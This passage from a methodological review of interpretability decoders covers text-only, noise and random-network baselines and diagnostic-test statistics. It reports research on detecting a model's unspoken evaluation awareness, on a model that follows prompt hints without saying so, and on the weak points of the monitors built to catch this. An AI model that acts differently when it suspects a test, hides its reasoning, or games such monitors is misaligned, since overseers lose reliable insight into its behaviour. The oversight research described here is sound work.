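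A well-informed person who had read only the prompt could beat all three baselines. To test whether the model has contributed anything, we need baselines that use the text alone or a model with random weights.

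## Baselines that remove the model's contribution: text only, noise and random networks

A verbalizer can beat both matched control words and shuffled targets while still answering from the prompt and its own general knowledge, as in the Sagrada Familia example. Researchers can test what the model under study contributed by removing that contribution, keeping the rest of the procedure the same, and checking how much of the success remains. They can give the decoder the text instead of the hidden states, feed it noise, or randomise the weights of the model under study.

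### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two verbalizers, Patchscopes and one they trained on the LatentQA data, with a model that saw only the text. They define privileged information as what someone could learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

The six tasks came from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. In each task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read a short passage, and the verbalizer, built from the same model, had to supply a related fact, such as the currency of a country in the passage. For the text-only baseline, the researchers gave Llama the passage and the question as an ordinary prompt. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

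| Task | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation a star belongs to | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

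On average, the trained verbalizer did no better with the hidden states than the untrained model did with the text. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the verbalizer did worse (0.61 against 0.68), and Patchscopes averaged 0.27. Success on these tasks is therefore not evidence of privileged information.

The two athlete tasks are a partial exception. The trained verbalizer's lead on them is statistically significant, and both tasks have more than a thousand examples. The lead may reflect information in the hidden states, but the text-only model was also at a disadvantage, because chat models tend to give long answers and answers were limited to 20 tokens. With Ministral, the text-only model was ahead on the sport task.

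The figures for Patchscopes depend heavily on the scoring. Li and colleagues inserted each hidden state at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. They then averaged the results over source layers 1 to 15. When they used only source layer 15 and inserted its hidden state only at the verbalizer's first layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.04 and 0.22 on the six tasks. Both the source layers and the number of guesses changed, so some of the drop may come from the choice of source layer.

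Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors. The higher average is still well below the text-only score, but the 0.11 increase is larger than many differences between methods that papers report as findings.

### Rebuilding the prompt

The text-only result shows that these tasks can be done without hidden states. The verbalizer never sees the text, so the result doesn't show that it relies on the text. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the verbalizer could recover the text from the hidden states.

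They trained a separate model, an inverter, to reconstruct a passage from its hidden states at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages unrelated to the six tasks. Given the states at all token positions, it reproduced new passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. Given only the last token's state, the better of two inverters scored 13. It kept the sentence structure but got details wrong. For example, it changed a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 to a team moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

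An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64 with the full reconstructions, the same as the trained verbalizer, and about 0.31 with reconstructions from a single token. Patchscopes, which also uses a single token's state, averaged about 0.10 when restricted to the same source layer and one target layer.

A verbalizer could therefore score this well by recovering the prompt and answering from facts it has learned itself. The six tasks can't show whether it does, because the two models have learned the same facts.

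### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues next gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites (food, drink, music, sport and board game), and trained only the target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The verbalizer received hidden states from the sentence "My name is …" and had to supply the attributes.

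In the first of three versions, the attributes suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, the names and attributes were invented, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. The results below are for country of origin.

| What the target model had learned | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
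|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row alone would have looked like a success, since the trained verbalizer scored twice as high as the text-only model. With Ministral, the verbalizer scored 1.00 and the text-only model 0.03. But the verbalizer scored barely above zero once the countries could no longer be guessed from the names. The text-only model could have made the same guesses from the names, but it often refused or ran past the 20-token limit with chatty replies. A text-only baseline is fair only if the text-only model is as willing to guess as the verbalizer and answers as briefly.

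When the researchers also scored the answers from the shuffled version against the original attributes, the trained verbalizer's accuracy on countries rose from 0.03 to 0.94. For example, it answered as though Mohammad Aziz were Pakistani, even though the model it was reading had learned that he was French.

Much of Patchscopes' apparent advantage on shuffled sports and board games came from having more guesses. It scored 0.24 and 0.27 with 32 guesses, while the text-only model scored 0.03 and 0.00 with one. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model 32 guesses too, it scored 0.19 on both.

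The zeros in the third version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the invented facts and recalled them 50 to 92% of the time when asked directly, but a verbalizer that has never encountered the word "Zephyrball" might be unable to produce it even if the hidden state represents the sport clearly. The shuffled version is the better test because it uses only familiar words.

It is also unclear whether the hidden states contained the facts at all. In a larger version with 200 invented people and at most ten values per attribute, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the attributes from layer 15. It got 18 to 38% right on 40 people it hadn't seen. Guessing among ten equally common values would give 10%, so this is weak evidence that the facts were there. If they weren't, a low score would count only against a verbalizer that gave confident answers such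 as "Pakistan".

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, with a verbalizer that knew the invented people and a target model that didn't. The trained verbalizer still gave the right attribute 12 to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes 24 to 50%. They argue that a faithful translation would have scored zero. Guessing among ten known values would score above zero, especially with 32 outputs, but 45% from a single output is hard to explain by guessing.

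One proposed test uses prompts that the verbalizer and the target model answer differently. If the verbalizer's answer moves toward the target model's when it receives that model's hidden states, it must be getting information from them. Using a verbalizer from another model family would make such disagreements easy to find, but this doesn't work well yet. A Ministral verbalizer trained to read Llama's hidden states averaged about 0.08 on the six original tasks.

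These results apply to two methods and to models with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic (2026) has since introduced natural language autoencoders, the kind of verbalizer that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used on models with secret words. These are trained to rebuild the hidden state from their descriptions, which ties the descriptions more closely to it. But restating the prompt would also help rebuild the state, so natural language autoencoders need the same tests.

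### Noise in place of brain signals

Researchers who decode text from brain recordings had this problem earlier. Several groups had trained systems to reconstruct the sentence a person was reading from their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. These systems used a pretrained language model to write the text. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the EEG with random numbers.

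They tried every combination of EEG and noise in training and testing. They also ran the tests with and without teacher forcing, used in earlier evaluations, which gives the system the correct previous words before it predicts each new one. The table shows BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words, for a system built on the language model BART.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
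|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The system trained and tested on noise did slightly better than the one trained and tested on EEG. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, because a language model given the first half of a sentence can often guess the next word. Without teacher forcing, the output had little to do with the text. For one lukewarm film review, the system trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

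With another language model, T5, and no teacher forcing, EEG scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than noise. Jo and colleagues don't give uncertainties for these scores, so the difference could be a weak signal or chance.

The field has been slower to change its practice than to accept this criticism. The review *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) recommends noise baselines and testing without teacher forcing. But *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still rely on teacher forcing because they produce no output worth assessing without it.

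The same design works for verbalizers. Training a verbalizer on real hidden states and testing it on substitutes shows whether its output depends on its input. Training it on substitutes too shows how accurate it can be just by learning which answers are common. Hidden states from unrelated prompts make better substitutes than random numbers, because a verbalizer may produce gibberish when given a vector unlike any it has seen, which would make the baseline too easy to beat.

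Another baseline removes the verbalizer's training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests an activation oracle, a verbalizer made of a base model and a trained add-on. On one set of chat prompts, the oracle predicted the model's evaluation marker with an AUC of 0.562, against 0.431 for the base model alone. The apparent gain from training is 0.13, but the base model did reliably worse than chance, so reversing its answers would have given an AUC of 0.569, about the same as the oracle's.

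### Counting words

When the task is to detect a behaviour, a simple text-only baseline is a classifier that counts the words in the transcript. A reader's comment under *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* compares the J-lens with this kind of baseline. The commenter fixed the analysis in advance and tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model known to follow hints in the prompt without mentioning them.

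The J-lens scored 0.746 on new cases, presumably an AUC. The baseline scored 0.690 using TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to words found in most texts. The 0.056 lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand, so the commenter concludes that the lens has not yet been shown to be better than reading the transcript.

For the control in this test, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts and kept the original labels. A lens that detects hint-following should score 0.5 here, because there was no hint to follow. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but the interval excludes 0.5, possibly because models follow hints more often on hard questions, and a question is just as hard without its hint. If so, the lens was partly detecting difficulty, and its lead over the proper baseline is 0.155, not 0.246. The commenter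 also reports that the signal survived when the model's written reasoning was removed, but the score was then 0.620, barely above the control's 0.591. These numbers are limited evidence, because they come from one comment about one specially trained model.

Some baselines don't even use the words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests signals for ranking the positions in a transcript against two baselines that it calls "free". The first uses only how far through the transcript a position is and how long the transcript is. The second also uses the speaker's role and the position's place within its segment. Both are trained on four fifths of the transcripts and tested on the remaining fifth. If a signal from the hidden states can't beat these baselines, it may only be picking out something like the start of each reply.

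For open-ended findings, the text-only baseline has to be a reader who sees only the transcript. The review describes a case in which J-lens readouts suggested that Claude had interpreted part of its input as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model). The reviewer was impressed because this idea hadn't occurred to them on first reading, which amounts to an informal baseline with one reader. A more rigorous version would ask several people or language models to list hypotheses from the transcript alone, then count how many of them listed the one the lens suggested. The reviewer considers the J-lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for validating them, and a good hypothesis can be useful even if a careful reader would also have reached it.

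### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the usual analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional scenes. They had tested each small volume of the scan separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some volumes passed by chance.

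*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, using a language model with random weights in place of the dead salmon. The model, BERT, was given 300 sentences from film reviews. The analysis averaged the hidden states over each sentence and tested which components correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network was untrained. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a probe trained on the same hidden states also predicted sentiment better than chance.

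A probe can classify sentences from a random network's activations because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. "Awful" and "superb" still get different vectors, and each word gets much the same vector every time. The average over a sentence is therefore a rough record of its words. The probe can learn from labelled examples which words go with which label, so it is in effect a word-count classifier.

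The proposed remedy is to train the same probe on many randomised copies of the network and compare the real network's result with theirs. The p-value comes from the permutation formula given earlier, with 100 random networks in place of the shuffles.

Large effects can shrink or disappear against this baseline. In an invented example, a probe gets 80% right where guessing gets 50%, and probes on random networks average 76%, varying by about 3 points. The trained network is 30 points better than guessing but only 4 points better than the random networks, which is within the usual variation. In the sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers trended toward beating them. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat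 the random networks.

A third experiment used Pythia-160M to test whether hidden states for place names encode latitude and longitude. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the tokens have before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the model's layers do add geographical structure, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

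Randomising all of a network's weights tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests what the layers add to the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained models and random rotations of the hidden states. A rotation takes very little compute, but it suits lenses better than probes. A linear probe can learn the rotated directions and score as before, while a lens uses fixed directions and will produce noise.

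A fully random network is an easy baseline for a lens to beat. The logit lens isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't learn which scrambled vector means what. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that process speech, and finds the spoken words as text tokens in the middle layers of several of them. No transcription appears in a randomly initialised model, so the paper can attribute the transcription to training. But a decoded "Spain" would pass this test whether the model had identified the country or had only learned that certain words go together. Text-only baselines and control words from the same category are harder tests for lenses.

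### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another tool for making hidden states readable. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers then give a language model texts where a feature is active, and the model generates an explanation, such as "legal terms". They score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

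In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. For the largest model, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one. The gap was wider for the small models.

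As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time, and the scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore depend on word identity, which a random network without this noise preserves. For example, "active on the word *the*" is an excellent explanation of a feature that responds only to that word. Heap and colleagues also found a measure that distinguishes the trained model from the random versions. In the trained model, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they are more abstract, while features in the random versions respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

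A second study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the decoder, a sparse autoencoder. It trained the rest of the autoencoder on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version had fixed random feature directions, another had fixed random rules for when a feature is active, and a third had directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

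| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The third version is only partly random, because training can change its directions as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Up to 36% of a direction's squared length can therefore be learned. Even so, if these scores measured how well autoencoders find a model's own features, fully trained ones should have done much better.

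Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore score well on the standard measures and still miss most of the features.

### When the text gives the answer away

A decoder that fails to beat a text-only baseline may still be right. If every competent reader of the Sagrada Familia prompt answers "Spain", the text-only baseline is 100%, and even a perfect decoder could only tie with it. The model may well represent Spain, and the decoder may well have found that representation, but this comparison can't test either claim.

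*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise notes that the layers in its experiments that failed to beat the random networks may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of that information is in the token embeddings and survives random layers. Comparing against random networks measures what the trained layers add. Researchers can use a weaker baseline if they claim only that the information is present at a layer.

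Two methods with equal averages can also succeed on different cases. Suppose a verbalizer and a text-only reader each get 64 of 100 cases right. If they are the same 64 cases, the hidden states added nothing. If only 44 overlap, the verbalizer got 20 right that the text-only reader missed. Some of those will be luck, and running the text-only reader a second time shows how many cases change between runs. If only four or five change, the other 15 or so of the 20 are worth examining.

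The best test prompts are those where the text and the model lead to different answers. If a model wrongly places the Sagrada Familia in Portugal, a text-only baseline will output "Spain", and a decoder that reads the model should output "Portugal". Models trained to keep a word secret also work, as long as the prompt doesn't hint at the word. A study can collect factual errors like the first example by running the model on a few thousand questions and keeping those where it consistently gives the same wrong answer. There may be only a few dozen, but unlike prompts where the text and the model agree, they can show whether the decoder reads the model or infers the answer from the text.

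## Reading a decoder as a diagnostic test

Control words, shuffled targets and text-only readers all measure how often a procedure would succeed even if the claim were false. A study that includes one of them has two rates, such as hits on 60% of targets and 4% of control words. Readers still need to know how much to trust a single hit. Doctors face the same question with tests that come back positive for some healthy people, and the measures medical statisticians use to answer it also work for decoders.

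### The two-by-two table

Clinical researchers evaluate a test by comparing its results in a group of patients with a reference standard, the best available method of deciding who has the disease. Each patient is then a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative. *The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) derives the common measures of test performance from the counts of these four outcomes.

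For a decoder, each patient is a token position in a prompt. Having the disease means that the hidden state there contains the target, and a positive test is a hit under a stated k and match rule.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| No hit | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Each column gives one rate:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

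The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. It equals the null baseline if the cases in the right-hand column fit the claim. If a study searches every position in a prompt, each whole prompt counts as one patient, and a hit at any position makes the test positive. The search has to be the same in both columns.

Pass@k is sensitivity alone. A list that contains every token in the vocabulary has a pass@k of 100%, just as a doctor who diagnoses every patient with every disease never misses one. The specificity of such a list is zero, but a study can only find this out from prompts in which the target is absent. Many decoding studies have none. Every prompt in their test sets has the target by design, so the right-hand column is empty and every hit is automatically correct. Shuffled targets are a cheap way to fill it, since "Spain" is usually absent when the prompt concerns Mount Fuji.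 (Establishing that a word really is present or absent can be difficult, as the next section explains.)

### A constructed example

Suppose a study has 200 prompts with the target and 200 without it. With a list of k = 100 tokens, the lens gets 120 hits on the first group and 8 on the second, a false-positive rate of 4%. With k = 1,000, it gets 160 and 40. The 4% rate is realistic, since Ni and Zou found rates of 2 to 5% for control entities at k = 100.

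| Measure | Formula | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Positive likelihood ratio (LR+) | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 15 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio (LR−) | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Youden's index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | (TP × TN) / (FP × FN) | 36 | 16 |

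A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs with and without the target. At k = 100, a hit is 15 times as likely when the target is present as when it is absent. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, cite a common rule that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. By this rule, a hit is strong evidence at k = 100 but not at k = 1,000, and a miss isn't strong evidence of absence at either length.

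Youden's index is the hit rate when the target is present minus the hit rate when it is absent. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) wanted an objective way to compare tests that only partly separate the sick from the healthy. The index is 0 for a test that is positive equally often in both groups and 1 for a perfect test. The diagnostic odds ratio divides the odds of a hit when the target is present (120 to 80) by the odds when it is absent (8 to 192). It is 1 for a useless test and has no upper limit.

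The measures disagree about which list is better. The positive likelihood ratio and the odds ratio favour 100 tokens, while Youden's index and the negative likelihood ratio favour 1,000. Splitting the results by rank shows why:

| Rank of the target | Target present | Target absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 120 | 8 | 15 |
| 101–1,000 | 40 | 32 | 1.25 |
| Below 1,000th place | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

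A rank between 101 and 1,000 is almost no evidence of the target, because it occurs nearly as often without the target (16%) as with it (20%). The longer list combines these weak hits with the strong ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. Youden's index still goes up, because it improves whenever the extra hits are even slightly more frequent with the target than without it.

Deeks and Altman show the same pattern in smokers. The likelihood ratio for obstructive airway disease was 20.4 for people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, but only 1.01 for those with 20 to 40 years. They warn that reducing such results to positive or negative may discard useful information. A decoding study can avoid this by reporting a likelihood ratio for each band of ranks, so that readers can distinguish a hit at rank 3 from one at rank 90.

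If the study has to choose one k, the better value depends on how people will use the results. For someone who wants to publish the claim "the model represents Spain here", a hit needs to be convincing, so a k of 100 is better. Someone who wants to discard prompts where the target is probably absent, and check the rest by another method, loses fewer real cases with a k of 1,000.

### What a single odds ratio leaves out

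The diagnostic odds ratio is popular because it combines both columns in one number that doesn't depend on how many cases have the target. It also treats the two kinds of error alike. Suppose another lens gets hits on 96% of prompts with the target and 40% of prompts without it. Its odds ratio is also 36, but its positive likelihood ratio is only 2.4, so a hit from it is much weaker evidence that the target is present. Glas and colleagues also warn that tests with identical odds ratios can have very different consequences for patients.

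The stricter test had the higher odds ratio in the constructed example, but this is not always so. Glas and colleagues compare scans for detecting whether ovarian cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 93%, while MRI had 95% and 80%. MRI had the higher odds ratio (77 against 31), but ultrasound had the higher positive likelihood ratio (10 against 4.8). A surgeon would reasonably prefer ultrasound when deciding whether to trust a positive scan, and MRI when deciding whether to trust a negative one.

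A weak test can have an impressive odds ratio. In *Limitations of the odds ratio*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2004) calculate that a marker with an odds ratio of 3, which would count as a strong association in epidemiology, finds only 25% of the true cases when its false-positive rate is 10%. A decoding paper could likewise report an odds ratio of 3 for a lens that misses three out of four targets.

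The odds ratio is undefined when a cell is empty, which often happens with short lists. A common fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts. If a list of ten gave 60 hits on 200 prompts with the target and none on the other 200, the corrected odds ratio would be about 173. With one false hit, no correction would be needed and the odds ratio would be about 85. Because a single prompt can halve the odds ratio, it shouldn't be used to decide which of two lenses is better, and the counts themselves are more informative.

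Odds ratios are more useful for measuring what a decoder adds to other evidence. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the odds that the target is present from several results at once:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = \alpha + \beta_1\,(\text{text-only reader names the word}) + \beta_2\,(\text{lens hit}).$$

Here $e^{\beta_2}$ is the odds ratio of a lens hit among cases where the text-only reader gave the same answer. If it is near 1, the lens adds little to the text. Glas and colleagues illustrate this use with a model of heart-rhythm disorders, in which palpitations had an odds ratio of 3.0 after adjustment for age, sex, breathlessness and medication. An adjusted ratio depends on which other variables are in the model, so a lens that adds a lot to a weak text-only reader may add nothing to a better one.

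### How often a hit is right

Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth and give the probability of a hit. A person looking at a hit needs the reverse, the probability that the target is there. This is the positive predictive value. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give it in terms of the prevalence $p$, the share of cases that have the target:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sens}\cdot p}{\text{sens}\cdot p+(1-\text{spec})(1-p)}.$$

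The negative predictive value is the probability that the target is absent after a miss:

$$\text{NPV}=\frac{\text{spec}\cdot(1-p)}{\text{spec}\cdot(1-p)+(1-\text{sens})\,p}.$$

Odds make the first calculation easier. The odds after a hit equal the odds before it times the positive likelihood ratio. If one case in 100 has the target, the odds before a hit are 1 to 99. If the likelihood ratio is 15, a hit raises the odds to 15 to 99, or a probability of 13%.

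| Share of cases with the target | Hit is right, k = 100 | Hit is right, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Only the first row matches the constructed study, which had equal numbers of prompts with and without the target. The lens is the same in every row. Altman and Bland make the same point with liver scans. An abnormal scan was right 88% of the time in the original study, where three quarters of patients had an abnormal liver, but it would be right 45% of the time in a clinic where a quarter of patients did.

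This matters most when people scan a model for words they don't expect to find. Suppose an auditor searches 100,000 conversations for "blackmail", and the concept is present in the hidden states in 100 of them. With the lens from the example and k = 100, the auditor gets 60 true hits and 3,996 false ones, despite the lens's high specificity of 96%. Any of the false hits could look alarming in a report, especially next to a few related words.

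The scan is still useful for deciding what to read first. The auditor can read about 4,000 conversations instead of 100,000 and find 60 of the 100 real cases. But each hit needs further evidence before it counts as a finding. A positive result from a second test with the same likelihood ratio, whose errors are independent of the first's, would raise the probability from 1.5% to 18%. A hit in the next layer isn't independent evidence, since neighbouring layers tend to produce the same false hits.

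At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a single hit would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to be right half the time. With a sensitivity of 60%, this allows one false hit in about 1,700 prompts without the target. A study with 200 such prompts would usually produce no false hits, even at several times that rate.

Prevalence also affects the choice of k. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens finds another 20% of the real cases and adds false hits on another 16% of the rest. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false hit costs $C_{\text{false}}$, the longer list is worthwhile when

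$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}}}>\frac{0.16\,(1-p)}{0.20\,p}.$$

If half the cases have the target, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the longer list is better even if a miss is slightly less bad than a false hit. If 1 in 1,000 cases has the target, the right-hand side is about 800, so the longer list is better only if a miss is more than about 800 times as bad as a false hit. In the scan for "blackmail", the longer list would find 20 more real cases and produce 15,984 more false hits.

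Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that anyone who picks a cut-off by Youden's index implicitly accepts a ratio between the costs of a miss and a false hit, and that this ratio changes with the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the index gives the lowest expected cost only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false hit. Some safety auditors might accept that ratio, but they should choose it explicitly.

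Researchers can also estimate predictive values by checking a sample of positive results and a sample of negative ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* did this for a language model judge that flags written reasoning in which another model mentions being tested. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 32 of 35 flagged passages and all 15 unflagged ones, which gives predictive values of 91% and 100%. The sample has far too few unflagged passages to estimate sensitivity. If the judge flags one passage in ten, and 5% of the unflagged passages do mention testing, its sensitivity is only 67%, but a sample of 15 unflagged passages would still include none of those mentions 46% of the time.

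### Curves instead of cut-offs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes the need to choose a single k. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as k goes from zero to the size of the vocabulary. The constructed lens's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.04, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.80) to (1, 1). The curve for a random ranking follows the diagonal.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it as the probability that a randomly chosen case with the target ranks better than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. One could check this for all 40,000 pairs of prompts in the constructed study. Joining the study's four points with straight lines gives an area of 0.84.

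The part of the curve beyond a false-positive rate of 20% contributes 0.72 of the 0.84 AUC, but nobody would use lists that long. Two lenses can therefore have the same AUC even if one is much better at the short lists that people read. Some clinical studies instead report a partial area, which covers only a chosen part of the curve.

An AUC is also hard to picture. Glas and colleagues show how to convert it to an odds ratio, assuming that ratio is the same at every cut-off. An AUC of 0.85 then corresponds to an odds ratio of 13, and 0.90 to 24. By the same formula, 0.72 corresponds to about 4. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a test with an odds ratio of 4 detects 31% of the true cases.

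### Evaluation awareness with known labels

These conversions help interpret the results of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Its reference standard is the symbol that the trained Qwen model adds to a response when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the system prompt says about whether the model is being evaluated. When the system prompt said that it was not, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of responses on all the prompt sets tested. Saying that it was being evaluated raised the rate on most of them.

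The study built its decoders from the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant, and tested whether they could predict it from the trained model's hidden states. The table gives AUCs at the last token before the model begins to reason.

| Prompt set | Responses with the symbol | Anthropic's J-lens word score | Evaluation minus deployment words (J-lens) | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
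|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8% | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 63.2% | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 11.7% | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of testing) | 4.8% | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

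The 22 J-lens scores are of three kinds: the raw score for a group of words, that score minus the score for control words, and the score for evaluation words minus the score for deployment words. The study's tables give AUCs for only the two shown here. They give no AUC for the raw version of either, so the benefit of subtracting control words is unclear. No method in the table here is distinguishable from guessing on Triggers.

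A baseline of 0.5 is too low for the probes. The researchers also scored 12 neutral directions, unrelated to evaluation, and chose their layers in the same way. At this position, the neutral directions' median AUC across the prompt sets averaged 0.523, but the 95th percentile was 0.692. The best probe's median of 0.661 is below that percentile, so an irrelevant direction could have done as well. The J-lens difference score is slightly above the percentile, at 0.717, but it was the best of 22 scores, and neutral directions for a probe aren't an equivalent test for word lists.

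A decoder can reach a high AUC on BBH by detecting only the first word of the prompt. All the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any decoder in the table. At the first token of the user's message, before the model has processed the question, the J-lens difference score reaches 0.975, while Anthropic's score gets 0.022. An AUC of 0.022 separates the two groups as well as 0.978 does, but in the wrong direction. Both scores are distinguishing "Answer" from "Make". Without a text-only baseline to reveal this, a researcher might mistake the 0.975 for evidence of a nearly perfect detector.

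The best result without this problem is 0.821 on WildChat. Assuming a constant odds ratio, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9.5 and a sensitivity of 51% at a false-positive rate of 10%. In 2,000 WildChat prompts, about 296 would have the symbol. The score would flag about 150 of them along with 170 others, so slightly under half of its flags would be correct. If the model suspected a test in only 1% of conversations, about 5% of flags for that suspicion would be correct at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

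AUC doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but it does depend on which cases are in each group. When the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated, the symbol appeared in 62.1% of the WildChat responses, and the AUC of the same score fell from 0.821 to 0.663. The additional cases presumably had fewer signs of a test in the prompt itself, which made them harder to separate from the rest. Glas and colleagues similarly note that disease severity affects every measure of a test's performance. The study concludes that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken evaluation awareness, and its results support this, at least for this one model.

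### Counting false marks

An ROC curve needs one yes-or-no answer per case, but a readout is a list. Radiologists have a similar problem with mammograms, because a person or program can mark any number of suspicious spots on each one. A program that marks the tumour and six patches of healthy tissue is worse than one that marks only the tumour, though both correctly answer "cancer".

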